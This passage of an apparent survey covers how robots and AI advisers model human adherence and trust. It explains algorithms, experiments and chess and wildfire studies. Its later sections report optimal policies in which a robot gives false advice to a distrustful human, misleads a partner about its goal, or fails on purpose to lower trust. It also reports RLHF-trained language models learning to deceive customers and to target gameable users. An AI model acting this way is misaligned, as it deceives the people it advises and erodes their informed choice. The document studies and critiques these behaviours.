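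Partial adherence can also help when the robot's plan and the human's habits are wrong in different situations, because mixing them can work better than following either one alone. This cannot happen when the robot's plan is optimal. The model also leaves out the most common reason to override a machine, which is that the person has information it lacks.

The mixture also excludes compromises between the advice and the human's habit. For example, a driver whose car recommends gentle acceleration may accelerate a little harder than advised, but not as hard as usual. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore allows any human response function. A robot can plan with such a function in the same way, but it must estimate many more parameters.

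### Learning adherence during use

A robot that doesn't know $\theta$ can plan cautiously. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence lies in a range, the advice best for the bottom of the range also has the best worst case. In the tunnel example, a robot that knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 0.9 should recommend the street. But the human would have taken the street anyway, so the robot can't tell whether they followed its advice, and it could repeat the recommendation for years without learning that adherence was 0.9.

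Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, take the opposite approach. Their robot knows the task and the human's baseline policy, but not the adherence $\theta(s,a)$, which can differ for every piece of advice in every state. Their algorithm, UCB-AD, starts by assuming full adherence everywhere and then repeats four steps:

1. It computes the best advice for its current estimate of adherence.
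2. It gives that advice for one episode, such as one mission.
3. For each piece of advice, it updates the fraction of times the human followed it.
4. It adds a margin to each fraction, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and uses the total as its new estimate.

"UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate, in this case of the human's adherence. A high estimate is useful here because higher adherence never lowers the value the robot can achieve, so the robot's forecast is, with high probability, at least as high as the true optimum. If the advice does much worse than forecast, the human must have refused some of it, and the robot lowers its estimate after seeing those refusals.

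For an episode of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. A general-purpose algorithm of the same type has a bound $H$ times as large, because it has to relearn the effect of advice at every time step. UCB-AD can pool its observations, since adherence doesn't depend on the time. In tests on a simple video game with simulated players, it also learned faster than a leading general-purpose method.

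The guarantee still allows a lot of trial and error. Suppose true adherence in the tunnel example is 0.5. UCB-AD keeps recommending the tunnel until its estimate of adherence to the gear advice falls below 0.7. With the margins that Chen and colleagues specify, 1,000 planned missions and 95 per cent confidence, that takes more than 400 trips into the tunnel, about half of them without gear. This is acceptable in a video game, but with real people a designer would want to start from data about earlier users, or rule out advice that is dangerous when followed only in part.

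### Silence as an action

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, recommending what the human would do anyway has the same effect as saying nothing. Chen and colleagues make silence a separate action called "defer". If the robot defers, the human follows the baseline. If it recommends $a$, the human takes $a$ with probability $\theta(s,a)$ and otherwise chooses among the other actions.

The two definitions of adherence can give different predictions. Suppose a person takes the right action unprompted 90 per cent of the time, and $\theta$ is 0.7. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, recommending that action raises its probability to $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 97 per cent. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the recommendation lowers it to 70 per cent, which implies that the advice makes some people choose a different action.

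Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their main proofs by assuming that advice never makes the recommended action less likely. Recommending the best action is then always at least as good as silence, so the robot has no reason to stay silent. To give it one, they subtract a penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time it gives advice. The robot then speaks only when its advice, followed by the best later advice, is worth at least $\beta$ more than staying silent for the rest of the episode. In their video game, with $\beta = 0.3$, the robot gave a simulated points-chasing player advice mainly in the parts of the course with obstacles, and gave a cautious player none where there was little except obstacles. Designers who find $\beta$ hard to choose can instead limit the number of recommendations per episode.

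Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, derive the cost of speaking from the human's response to it. Their simulated person makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Alone, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, and the person follows it with a probability equal to their current engagement $e$, which changes after each decision:

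- If the AI gave advice and the person would have been right without it, $e$ falls to $0.7e$.
- If the person needed help, whether or not they followed the advice, $e$ rises to $e + 0.3(1-e)$.
- If the AI was silent, $e$ rises in the same way after a mistake and otherwise stays the same.

Over 100 decisions, with the situation changing every 20, a planned policy of selective advice led to correct decisions 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for constant advice and 77 per cent for no advice.

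The difference comes from engagement, which falls from 1 to 0.03 after ten redundant recommendations in a row. A person who has had constant advice therefore ignores the AI when the situation becomes unfamiliar and they need its help. Engagement then takes three decisions on average to recover to about 0.46, and the person makes avoidable mistakes in the meantime. The selective policy gives no advice in familiar situations, so engagement stays high for the unfamiliar ones.

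The advantage of selective advice is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. When situations changed at random, selective advice averaged 86.6 per cent and constant advice 83.6. When the person was right only 80 per cent of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise constantly. Under the update rule, a mistake made while the AI is silent raises engagement as much as a successful rescue does, so an AI rewarded for engagement alone could do well by letting people fail. The reward here counts only correct decisions, which works against that.

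Steyvers and Mayer did not test their model on people, but an experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, supports part of it. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised every time or only some of the time. The AI withheld advice at random, so its advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right. Selective advice made participants who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they got, but tended to make the others less likely to accept it. An adviser that withholds advice to keep people engaged may therefore make novices less engaged.

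In the experiment, self-described experts given constant advice accepted less and less of it, although all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with the experts' own judgement. This explanation differs from Steyvers and Mayer's model, in which only advice that the person didn't need reduces engagement.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) includes that effort in the robot's calculation. The robot advises after the person has made a first judgement, and learns when that particular person tends to be wrong and when they tend to accept a contradiction. For example, suppose a yes-or-no judgement is 70 per cent likely to be wrong and the person accepts half of all contradictions. Contradicting them reduces the chance of an error by $0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.2$. This is worth doing only if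 the loss from the time and effort of dealing with the disagreement is less than a fifth of the loss from an error.

### Advice for someone who will carry on alone

An adviser that can make only one recommendation faces an extreme version of the tunnel problem. The human may follow it, but will choose every later step alone. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in chess. Engines such as Stockfish rate a move on the assumption that near-perfect play will follow, so a move that wins for an engine may lead an ordinary player into a position they can't handle.

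Let $\pi_H$ be the player's own policy, $V^{\pi_H}(s)$ the expected result if the player continues alone from position $s$, and $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$ the expected result if they play move $a$ and then continue alone. The best single piece of advice is the move with the highest $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$, and the best moment to give it is where the gain

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s)$$

is largest. During a real game the adviser also has to decide whether to speak now or wait for a better opportunity that may never come.

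To estimate these values, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict the moves and results of players at any rating from 400 to 2800. They then simulated single interventions in 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. The value-aware move did better than Stockfish's at every rating, by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for those rated 2400. Stronger players' later moves are closer to those Stockfish assumes.

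The simulations also covered repeated interventions, with the same choice of moves. For players rated 800, the value-aware moves did better even when the adviser made half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only when the adviser made up to about 5 per cent of the moves. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves were better, because the player no longer had to find all the difficult follow-ups alone. Likewise, the tunnel becomes good advice once the human is likely enough to follow the next recommendation too.

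Detecting an effect of one or two percentage points in people would take tens of thousands of games, so for their human study Narayanan and colleagues picked 100 positions in which the simulation predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the value-aware move over both Stockfish's move and a typical human one. They recruited 20 players through chess clubs. Each played 30 games against the network, which was set to a similar level: ten after a value-aware move, ten after Stockfish's and ten after a human move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the value-aware moves than after either alternative, and for the weakest players the difference was more than 35 points. The strongest players did equally well with Stockfish's moves, probably because they found follow-ups that the network predicted they would miss.

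The 600 games show that the best move for a perfect player can be clearly worse for a weaker one, but they do not show how often such positions occur or whether people would accept the advice. Each game began from the position after the recommended move, so the players had no chance to refuse it.

### Narrowing the choices

Adherence also no longer matters if the human can choose only among actions that the robot allows. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system in a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish while the fire spreads at random from the others.

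An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The player may choose any tile whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows the first two and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allows the first three. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the AI in effect plays alone, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the human does. The system also adds a little random noise, which makes it easier to find a good value of $\varepsilon$.

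In the study, 1,600 participants each played ten games with various values of $\varepsilon$. The best results came at around 0.1, where participants scored 29.65 per cent better than people playing without restrictions, which means that roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles caught fire. They also scored 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone, although the AI was far better than unaided humans. The AI received the full state of the game, so the humans had no extra information, and their gain over the AI must have come from their choices among tiles that it rated almost equally.

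The best setting of $\varepsilon$ does at least as well on average as the human or the AI alone, because $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ are both available. But finding that setting takes many games, and Straitouri and colleagues use the same one in every state. The method also requires being able to forbid actions. A game can grey out a tile, but the robot in the search mission can't stop the human from entering a building without gear.

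### When adherence depends on earlier advice

People follow an adviser less after it has been wrong, which a fixed $\theta$ cannot represent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge this, but they doubt that a robot could plan with such changes in complex problems. They also warn that any particular rule for how adherence changes may be wrong. In the search mission, the numbers of earlier successes and failures were enough to describe trust, which gives some reason to think such planning is feasible.

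Their model can handle the objection in such cases with one change, because it allows a different $\theta$ in every state, and the state can include trust. In the original version, the next state depends only on what the human does, but trust also depends on advice that the human ignored, so the next state must be allowed to depend on the advice too. The robot then still faces an MDP, but the proofs that higher adherence always helps and that planning for the lowest plausible adherence is safe no longer apply.

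UCB-AD works less well when adherence changes. It averages over everything the human has done so far, so its estimates of adherence are too high after a run of bad advice. Adding ten levels of trust to the state to correct this would multiply its bound by 100 and require the robot to observe the level of trust. Its optimistic start would also lower adherence, which probably would not stay at 0.5 after 400 bad trips through a tunnel.

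Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, build changing adherence into the learning problem from the start. An app recommends at most one treatment a day, such as a short walk, and may also recommend nothing. With a single treatment, the patient's engagement $x_t$ changes as follows:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + c\,d_t + w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, $d_t$ is 1 if the patient follows it, and $w_t$ is random noise. The number $a$ sets how long engagement lasts, $b$ is the effect of receiving a recommendation, and $c$ is the effect of following one. The probability of following a recommendation rises with $x_t$ along an S-shaped curve.

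Suppose each recommendation slightly annoys the patient ($b = -0.4$) and following one builds a habit ($c = 0.6$). If the patient complies with probability $p$, a recommendation changes the next day's engagement by $-0.4 + 0.6p$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above two-thirds. This is a reason for the app to send more recommendations to patients who are already likely to comply and fewer to the others, even if a recommendation today would have done them some good.

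Pulick and colleagues' algorithm learns these numbers for each patient during treatment. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. On simulated patients, based on data from a trial of prompts to reduce sitting at work, its losses in the worst cases were a third to a half of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, choosing the best treatment for the day worked about as well. The guarantee on total loss requires the app to observe engagement directly, through daily questionnaires.

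Even this model depends on how much the app asks and how often the patient complies, not on whether the advice was good. The same is true of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), in which reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. Its example is a driver who gradually stops checking a navigation app's directions and after a year can no longer find the way alone. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, engagement does depend on whether the advice was useful, but the AI is never wrong. To represent an adviser that makes mistakes, each of these models would need a term like the one for failures in the Beta model of trust.

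The chess results avoid the objection because the players could not refuse the move. In practice, value-aware advice could be hard to sustain, because a player who checks it with an engine will sometimes find that it wasn't the strongest move. Restricting the player's choices is less open to this problem. Straitouri and colleagues allow the player's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened in the game, and they judge each value of $\varepsilon$ by the results of whole games, which include any effects of earlier events on the player's behaviour. However, their players could not switch the system off, which a dissatisfied user outside an experiment probably would do.

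## When the optimal policy is to mislead the human

In most of the examples so far, the human gained by following the robot's best advice, even when a different plan would have been best for an expert. But a contrary human tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends when they distrust it, so the best recommendation can be the action that the robot calculates to be worse.

Suppose the search team reaches a site with a threat probability of 0.5, and the human's trust is 0.3. With the illustrative weights of 10 on health and 1 on time, the expected loss is 280 with gear and 540 without, so the honest recommendation is to wear gear. The table compares the two response models from the mission for a human who would wear gear half the time if deciding alone.

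| | Honest advice (gear) | False advice (no gear) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology: probability of gear | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reverse psychology: expected cost | 462 | 358 |
| Disuse: probability of gear | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Disuse: expected cost | 371 | 449 |

False advice saves 104 with the contrary human (reverse psychology) and loses 78 with the one who ignores the robot (disuse). At trust $\hat t$, the saving under reverse psychology is $260(1-2\hat t)$, which is positive whenever trust is below one half. The loss under disuse is $260\,\hat t$, so false advice never helps at a single site under disuse. Later sites don't alter these comparisons because, at a threat probability of exactly 0.5, both recommendations are equally likely to prove right and so have the same effect on trust.

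### Fifteen sites instead of one

At any other threat probability, the robot's choice also affects later trust. Guo and colleagues computed the optimal policy for their 2021 simulation at every combination of good and bad experience. With a contrary human, the optimal policy is to recommend the action the robot calculates to be best when trust is above about 0.5, and the opposite action when trust is below that. The value function is almost symmetric around this threshold, because a human who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably complies. The team does worst near the threshold, where advice has almost no effect.

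The robot therefore gains by moving trust away from 0.5 in either direction, and it can lower trust faster than it can raise it because failures have twice the weight of successes. For example, suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 30 and two sites remain, with threat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At the first site, the human will wear gear half the time whatever the robot recommends. Honest advice will probably prove right and raise trust to 0.57. False advice will probably prove wrong and lower it to 0.375, which is further from 0.5. The expected cost at the last site is 437 after honest advice and 421 after false advice. The robot should therefore advise the human to enter the first site unprotected when it is 90 per cent sure of a threat, purely to lower the human's trust.

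For the same reason, the simulated robot starts misleading people whose trust is slightly above 0.5. At the last site, it has no later trust to influence, so it starts misleading people at exactly 0.5.

Guo and colleagues also simulated robots that planned for the wrong kind of human. These are the average mission costs over 10,000 runs, using the paper's own weights, an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33:

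| | Human is contrary | Human ignores distrusted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plans for reverse psychology | 768 | 809 |
| Robot plans for disuse | 878 | 711 |

A robot that must choose one plan for the whole mission should plan for reverse psychology only if the human is at least 47 per cent likely to be contrary. The choice matters much less if initial trust is 0.67, when the two plans' costs are 798 and 801 with a contrary human. So a team with a contrary human does better when trust starts low, even though the robot's misleading advice lowers trust further, to an average of 0.22 by the end.

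Guo and colleagues found no manipulation under disuse, but this result depends partly on their weights. With those weights, the best advice and the advice most likely to prove right almost always agree. With weights of 10 and 1, the two can differ. In the earlier two-site example, adding one more dangerous site made it best for the robot to advise against gear that was worth wearing, to protect the human's trust. A robot can therefore have a reason to mislead even a human who isn't contrary.

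### Misleading a human about the robot's goal

Losey and Sadigh study a robot that misleads through its actions. The human doesn't know how large the robot's effort penalty is and has to infer it from the robot's actions. They compare four robot strategies, each optimal for a different model of the human. The table gives the results for the plate-carrying game, where the human starts out fairly confident that the penalty is low.

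| Strategy, and the human it assumes | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: already knows the robot's goal | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic: will believe any goal the robot chooses | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian: knows that the robot may try to influence them | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting: takes the robot's actions at face value | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

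"Trusting" has a narrower meaning here than "trust" does in the search mission. The trusting human assumes that the robot acts as if the human knew its goal. Such a robot would bring one plate instead of two only if its penalty weight were above 1/3, because a second plate in the same step earns 1 but adds three times the weight to the penalty. The robot's true weight is 0.2, but after seeing it bring a single plate, the trusting human estimates the weight at 0.43 and carries the next two.

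The Bayesian human considers that the robot may be tricking them. A robot with penalty weight $\theta$ scores $3-\theta$ if it brings one plate and leaves two to the human, and $4-8\theta$ if it carries all four. The trick therefore scores higher for any $\theta$ above 1/7, so a single plate is weak evidence that the robot finds carrying hard. The Bayesian human estimates $\theta$ at 0.22, and the robot has to carry everything. With no prior idea of $\theta$, however, even the Bayesian human estimates it at 0.57 and takes over. If the human is trusting, the robot gains 0.4 from the trick, the human loses 2 and the table ends up one plate short.

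Exploiting this kind of trust doesn't always hurt the human. In a second simulation, the two agents push a table towards a goal, and the human at first greatly underestimates how much the robot dislikes effort. The robot starts by pulling the table the wrong way, which moves the human's estimate closer to the truth and convinces the human to take over. Both agents do better than under the Nash or optimistic strategy. If the human doesn't learn from the robot's actions, the pulling is wasted and the other two strategies can do better.

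Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that also earned reward for the human's involvement. In half the trials, the robot began by unbalancing the pendulum. The participants did more of the work in these trials, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They also agreed less that the robot's goal was to keep it upright, giving an average rating of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 in the other trials. Their confidence that they understood the robot did not change significantly, so the robot misled them without their noticing.

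### Failing on purpose

A robot can also mislead people about its own ability. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot clears three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and a human can step in before it picks up an object. The team gets a reward of 1 for each bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass if the robot succeeds, and nothing if the human steps in. The team loses 4 if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass.

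The researchers first learned from 222 online participants how trust changes and how it affects people's decisions to step in. They then compared two robots, with 201 people online and 20 in person. One robot ignored trust and started with the glass, while the other started with the bottles and left the glass until last, when people trusted it more. With the second robot, online participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In person, the reductions were 100 and 71 per cent. The second robot's teams also earned significantly more reward in both experiments. Neither robot dropped anything, so the one that built trust was showing people an ability it had.

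The conflict between reward and trust appeared in simulations that used the learned model of people. The researchers gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass, allowed it to fail deliberately, and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Under the optimal policy, the robot began with the can to see whether the human would step in. If the human did not, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles to lower it, making the human more likely to rescue the glass.

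An unchallenged attempt on the glass has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$, while failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make an unchallenged attempt about 12 percentage points less likely. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged $-1.36$, compared with $-1.65$ for a policy that maximised trust, but no human participant faced a robot that failed on purpose.

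The robot arm misled the human partly because its actions were limited and it could not speak. If it could have asked someone to take the glass, it would have had much less reason to drop the bottles. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot can ask its supervisor for assistance. A policy that took trust into account performed better than one that ignored it, and according to the learned model, asking for help with a difficult task may even increase trust.

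### What counts as manipulation

Guo and colleagues put "manipulate" in quotation marks, and the word has no standard definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four features that a definition might use: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive and intent don't separate the cases here, because any robot that computes a best response to a human response function chooses its actions partly for their effect on the human, even if it always gives honest advice. The table therefore uses covertness, harm and two other common tests.

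| | False advice to a contrary human | Carrying only one plate | Dropping bottles on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploited error | Arguable | Yes | No, it corrects overtrust |
| Harm to the human's value | No | Yes | No |
| Covert influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as intentionally causing a listener's decision when the listener has a false belief that the speaker does not share. In the mission, the contrary human usually responds to "no gear" by putting on the gear, so they may have an accurate view of the danger. Their false belief is about what the robot has calculated. In the 30 per cent of cases where the human complies, the false advice sends them into a dangerous building without protection.

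Carroll and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Doing the opposite of what an accurate robot advises looks like such a weakness. But once trust is low, the optimal robot always recommends the worse action, so the human is right to do the opposite. In effect, the robot and the human have swapped the meanings of "gear" and "no gear". Whether the human is making an error therefore depends on whether we judge their behaviour as a response to an honest robot or to this one.

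*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* defines manipulation as influencing someone's actions in a way that gives them lower utility. The false advice is not manipulation by this definition, since it reduces the expected cost from 462 under honest advice to 358. But if the robot said nothing and the human wore gear half the time, the expected cost would be 410, so honest advice would count as manipulation when compared with silence. Silence would also give the team half the benefit of the false advice without any deception. A commenter on the proposal similarly objected that almost anything said to a group lowers somebody's utility.

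The harm test also depends on what the reward includes. The mission's reward has no term for being told the truth or for making one's own decisions, though people may value both. Carroll and colleagues give the example of making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations but arguably bypasses people's deliberation. Guo and colleagues raise the more practical concern that people who realise what the robot is doing may stop using it, which a 15-site mission doesn't account for.

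Whether the robot's policy counts as covert influence depends on what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. In the mission, the objective is open and shared, so this definition doesn't apply. Carroll and colleagues ask instead whether people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, and the contrary human certainly is.

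Covertness alone is a poor test of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target sees exactly what is going on. Influence can also be covert without being manipulative. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a cooking robot steers its partner towards points where people making different dishes would do different things next, so it learns sooner which meal the partner wants. The partner may not notice the steering, but the robot conveys nothing false and uses what it learns to help.

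Experiments can measure a manipulative method separately from the harm it does. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a language model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. Both measures are needed for cases like the mission, where the robot deceives the human but the effect on the human is good.

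### When the robot can change what the human wants

All of these calculations treat the human's reward as fixed. Suppose instead that the robot could persuade the human at the first site to care only a tenth as much about their health. Entering without gear would then have an expected cost of 90 by their new values, compared with the original 280 with gear, although it would still cost 540 by their old values. A robot that judges its success by how satisfied the human is afterwards therefore has a strong reason to make them careless about their health.

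Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward MDP*, in which the state includes the person's current way of evaluating outcomes and the AI's actions can change it. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first, Bob values this at $-100$. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each further showing at $+100$. The best policy depends on whose judgement counts:

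- If each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, the AI should convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.
- If only his final view counts, the AI should convert him even in a single step.
- If only his initial view counts, the AI should leave him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it should keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.
- If every possible version of Bob has to prefer the policy to no AI at all, the AI can only do nothing.

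Adding Bob's values to the state lets the AI predict how they will change, but doesn't determine which values should count. A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help either. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob if his current view counts, but it may still choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

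The same model can also describe influence that most people would welcome, such as teaching. Designers therefore can't identify manipulation from the mathematics alone and have to decide which changes in a person's values are legitimate.

### Do trained assistants learn to mislead?

The robots above calculate their policies from an explicit model of the human. Language models aren't programmed with one, but training can produce similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to give answers that people rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this training may reward models for manipulating users.

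Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop that has the same structure as the advice game. The assistant knows the features of three products, while the customer sees at most their prices and has to ask about the rest. The customer then buys one or none. True utility is 0 for buying nothing, $-1$ for a product that lacks a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price. Another language model played the customers and rated the assistant right after the conversation. During training, these ratings rose while true utility fell, eventually below zero, which means that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. When the customers saw the outcome of the purchase before rating the assistant, both ratings and true utility improved.

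In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues examined what the assistants had learned to say. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied whether it had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, said that it did:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
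| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Assuming the feature is equally likely to be present or absent and the assistant knows which, its "yes" was right 88 per cent of the time before training and 59 per cent afterwards. The model's internal beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims. This suggests that the model had stopped reporting its beliefs rather than become confused.

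Customers who find out that they bought the wrong television may stop listening. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback reduced their reliance on an unhelpful assistant's hints from 29 to 4 per cent, with no such fall among people who got none. When the assistant argued its case in conversation, its success rate fell from 61 to 42 per cent with feedback, but this change was not statistically significant. Misleading advice may therefore work longest where people rarely learn how their decisions turned out.

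A model can also learn which users to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise those users from background information, gave them that encouragement, and behaved normally with everyone else. This policy is a best response to two kinds of human, and the harmful behaviour is hard to find by testing the model on typical users.

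In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings: a life-coaching chatbot, a general chatbot that gives advice about risky behaviour, and a chatbot that answers political questions. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to responses that pleased them at the time but were bad for them or merely echoed their views. The main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the others.

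In the life-coaching setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of $-0.84$ between size and exploitation. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of $+0.81$ and $+0.72$. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. When they told the model it was a therapist, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. Larger models became safer, as in the life-coaching setting, only when the researchers also removed differences in writing style that revealed which users wanted approval. Larger models seem to be better both at acting on an explicit reason for caution and at spotting users who want approval.

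Safety training provided the protection in the life-coaching setting, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chatbots. The researchers could not predict which models would turn harmful from their answers before the experiment. Three models started with no gap between the two kinds of user and ended up very different. The reward didn't force any model to do harm, because harmless answers, such as those that asked the user questions, could also earn high ratings.

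In all four training experiments, language models gave the ratings in place of human users. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their simulated ratings with those of a second language model and found low agreement. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's leading ones, and because the effect of size reversed between settings, the results don't show whether larger models would be safer.

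## Changing the robot's reward and comparing the two games

A designer who does not want a robot to mislead a contrary human can change what the robot earns reward for. This turns the original game, $M$, into a modified game, $M'$, which has the same states, moves, transition probabilities and human response function and differs only in the robot's reward. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy in $M$ and $\pi'$ an optimal policy in $M'$. The price of the change is the performance loss:

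$$L = V_M^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V_M^{\pi'}(s_1)$$

Both terms are values in the original game, starting from the first state $s_1$. The loss is never negative, since no policy has a higher value in $M$ than $\pi^*$. The robot's value in $M'$ does not measure the loss, because it includes the extra reward.

### A bonus for gaining trust

In their 2021 simulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking bonus to the mission reward. At site $k$, the robot earns an extra

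$$\lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

if its advice proves right and so raises trust. The bonus is worth 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth. For comparison, an average site costs the team about 51. The idea is to make the robot build trust early and leave it free to concentrate on the mission later.

With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most states at the early sites, even when trust was slightly below one half. At the last site it still misled people who distrusted it, because almost none of the bonus remained. The table gives averages over 10,000 missions for an accurate robot that plans for a contrary human.

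| Actual human and initial trust | Mission cost without and with bonus | Final trust without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary, 0.67 | 798, 801 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| Contrary, 0.33 | 768, 833 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| Ignores distrusted advice, 0.67 | 716, 698 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| Ignores distrusted advice, 0.33 | 809, 763 | 0.22, 0.35 |

When trust starts high, the bonus adds almost nothing to the mission's cost. When trust starts low and the human really is contrary, the bonus adds 65 to the cost and leaves trust about where it began. When the robot is wrong about the human, the bonus lowers the cost, because giving misleading advice was a mistake.

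A better human model would help more in that last case. A robot that planned without a bonus for a human who ignores distrusted advice finished with trust of 0.48 and costs of 711 if it was right about the human and 878 if it was wrong. If trust starts at 0.33 and the robot does not know which kind of human it has, the bonus plan improves on the no-bonus plan for a contrary human only when the probability that the human is contrary is below 41 per cent. It improves on the no-bonus plan for a human who ignores distrusted advice only when that probability is above 54 per cent. At every probability, therefore, at least one of the no-bonus plans has a lower expected cost than the bonus plan.

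Guo and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by hand, and the formula does not show how much the bonus might reduce performance. A carelessly designed bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot earns reward for every rise in trust but gets no penalty for a fall, with no discounting, and the human has $(\alpha,\beta) = (20,10)$ in the Beta model, with the usual weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. Three successes raise trust from 0.67 to 0.83, for a total bonus of 0.167. A failure followed by two successes lowers trust to 0.40 and then raises it to 0.57, for a total bonus of 0.171. The robot therefore earns more by lowering trust first and then partly rebuilding it.

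### Shaping that cancels out

The remedy is to charge the robot for lost trust at the same rate as it earns reward for gained trust. In the general form of this idea, the designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number for every state, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is the level of trust and $\gamma = 1$, three successes earn 0.167 as before, but the failure and two successes now earn $-0.095$, which is the net change in trust.

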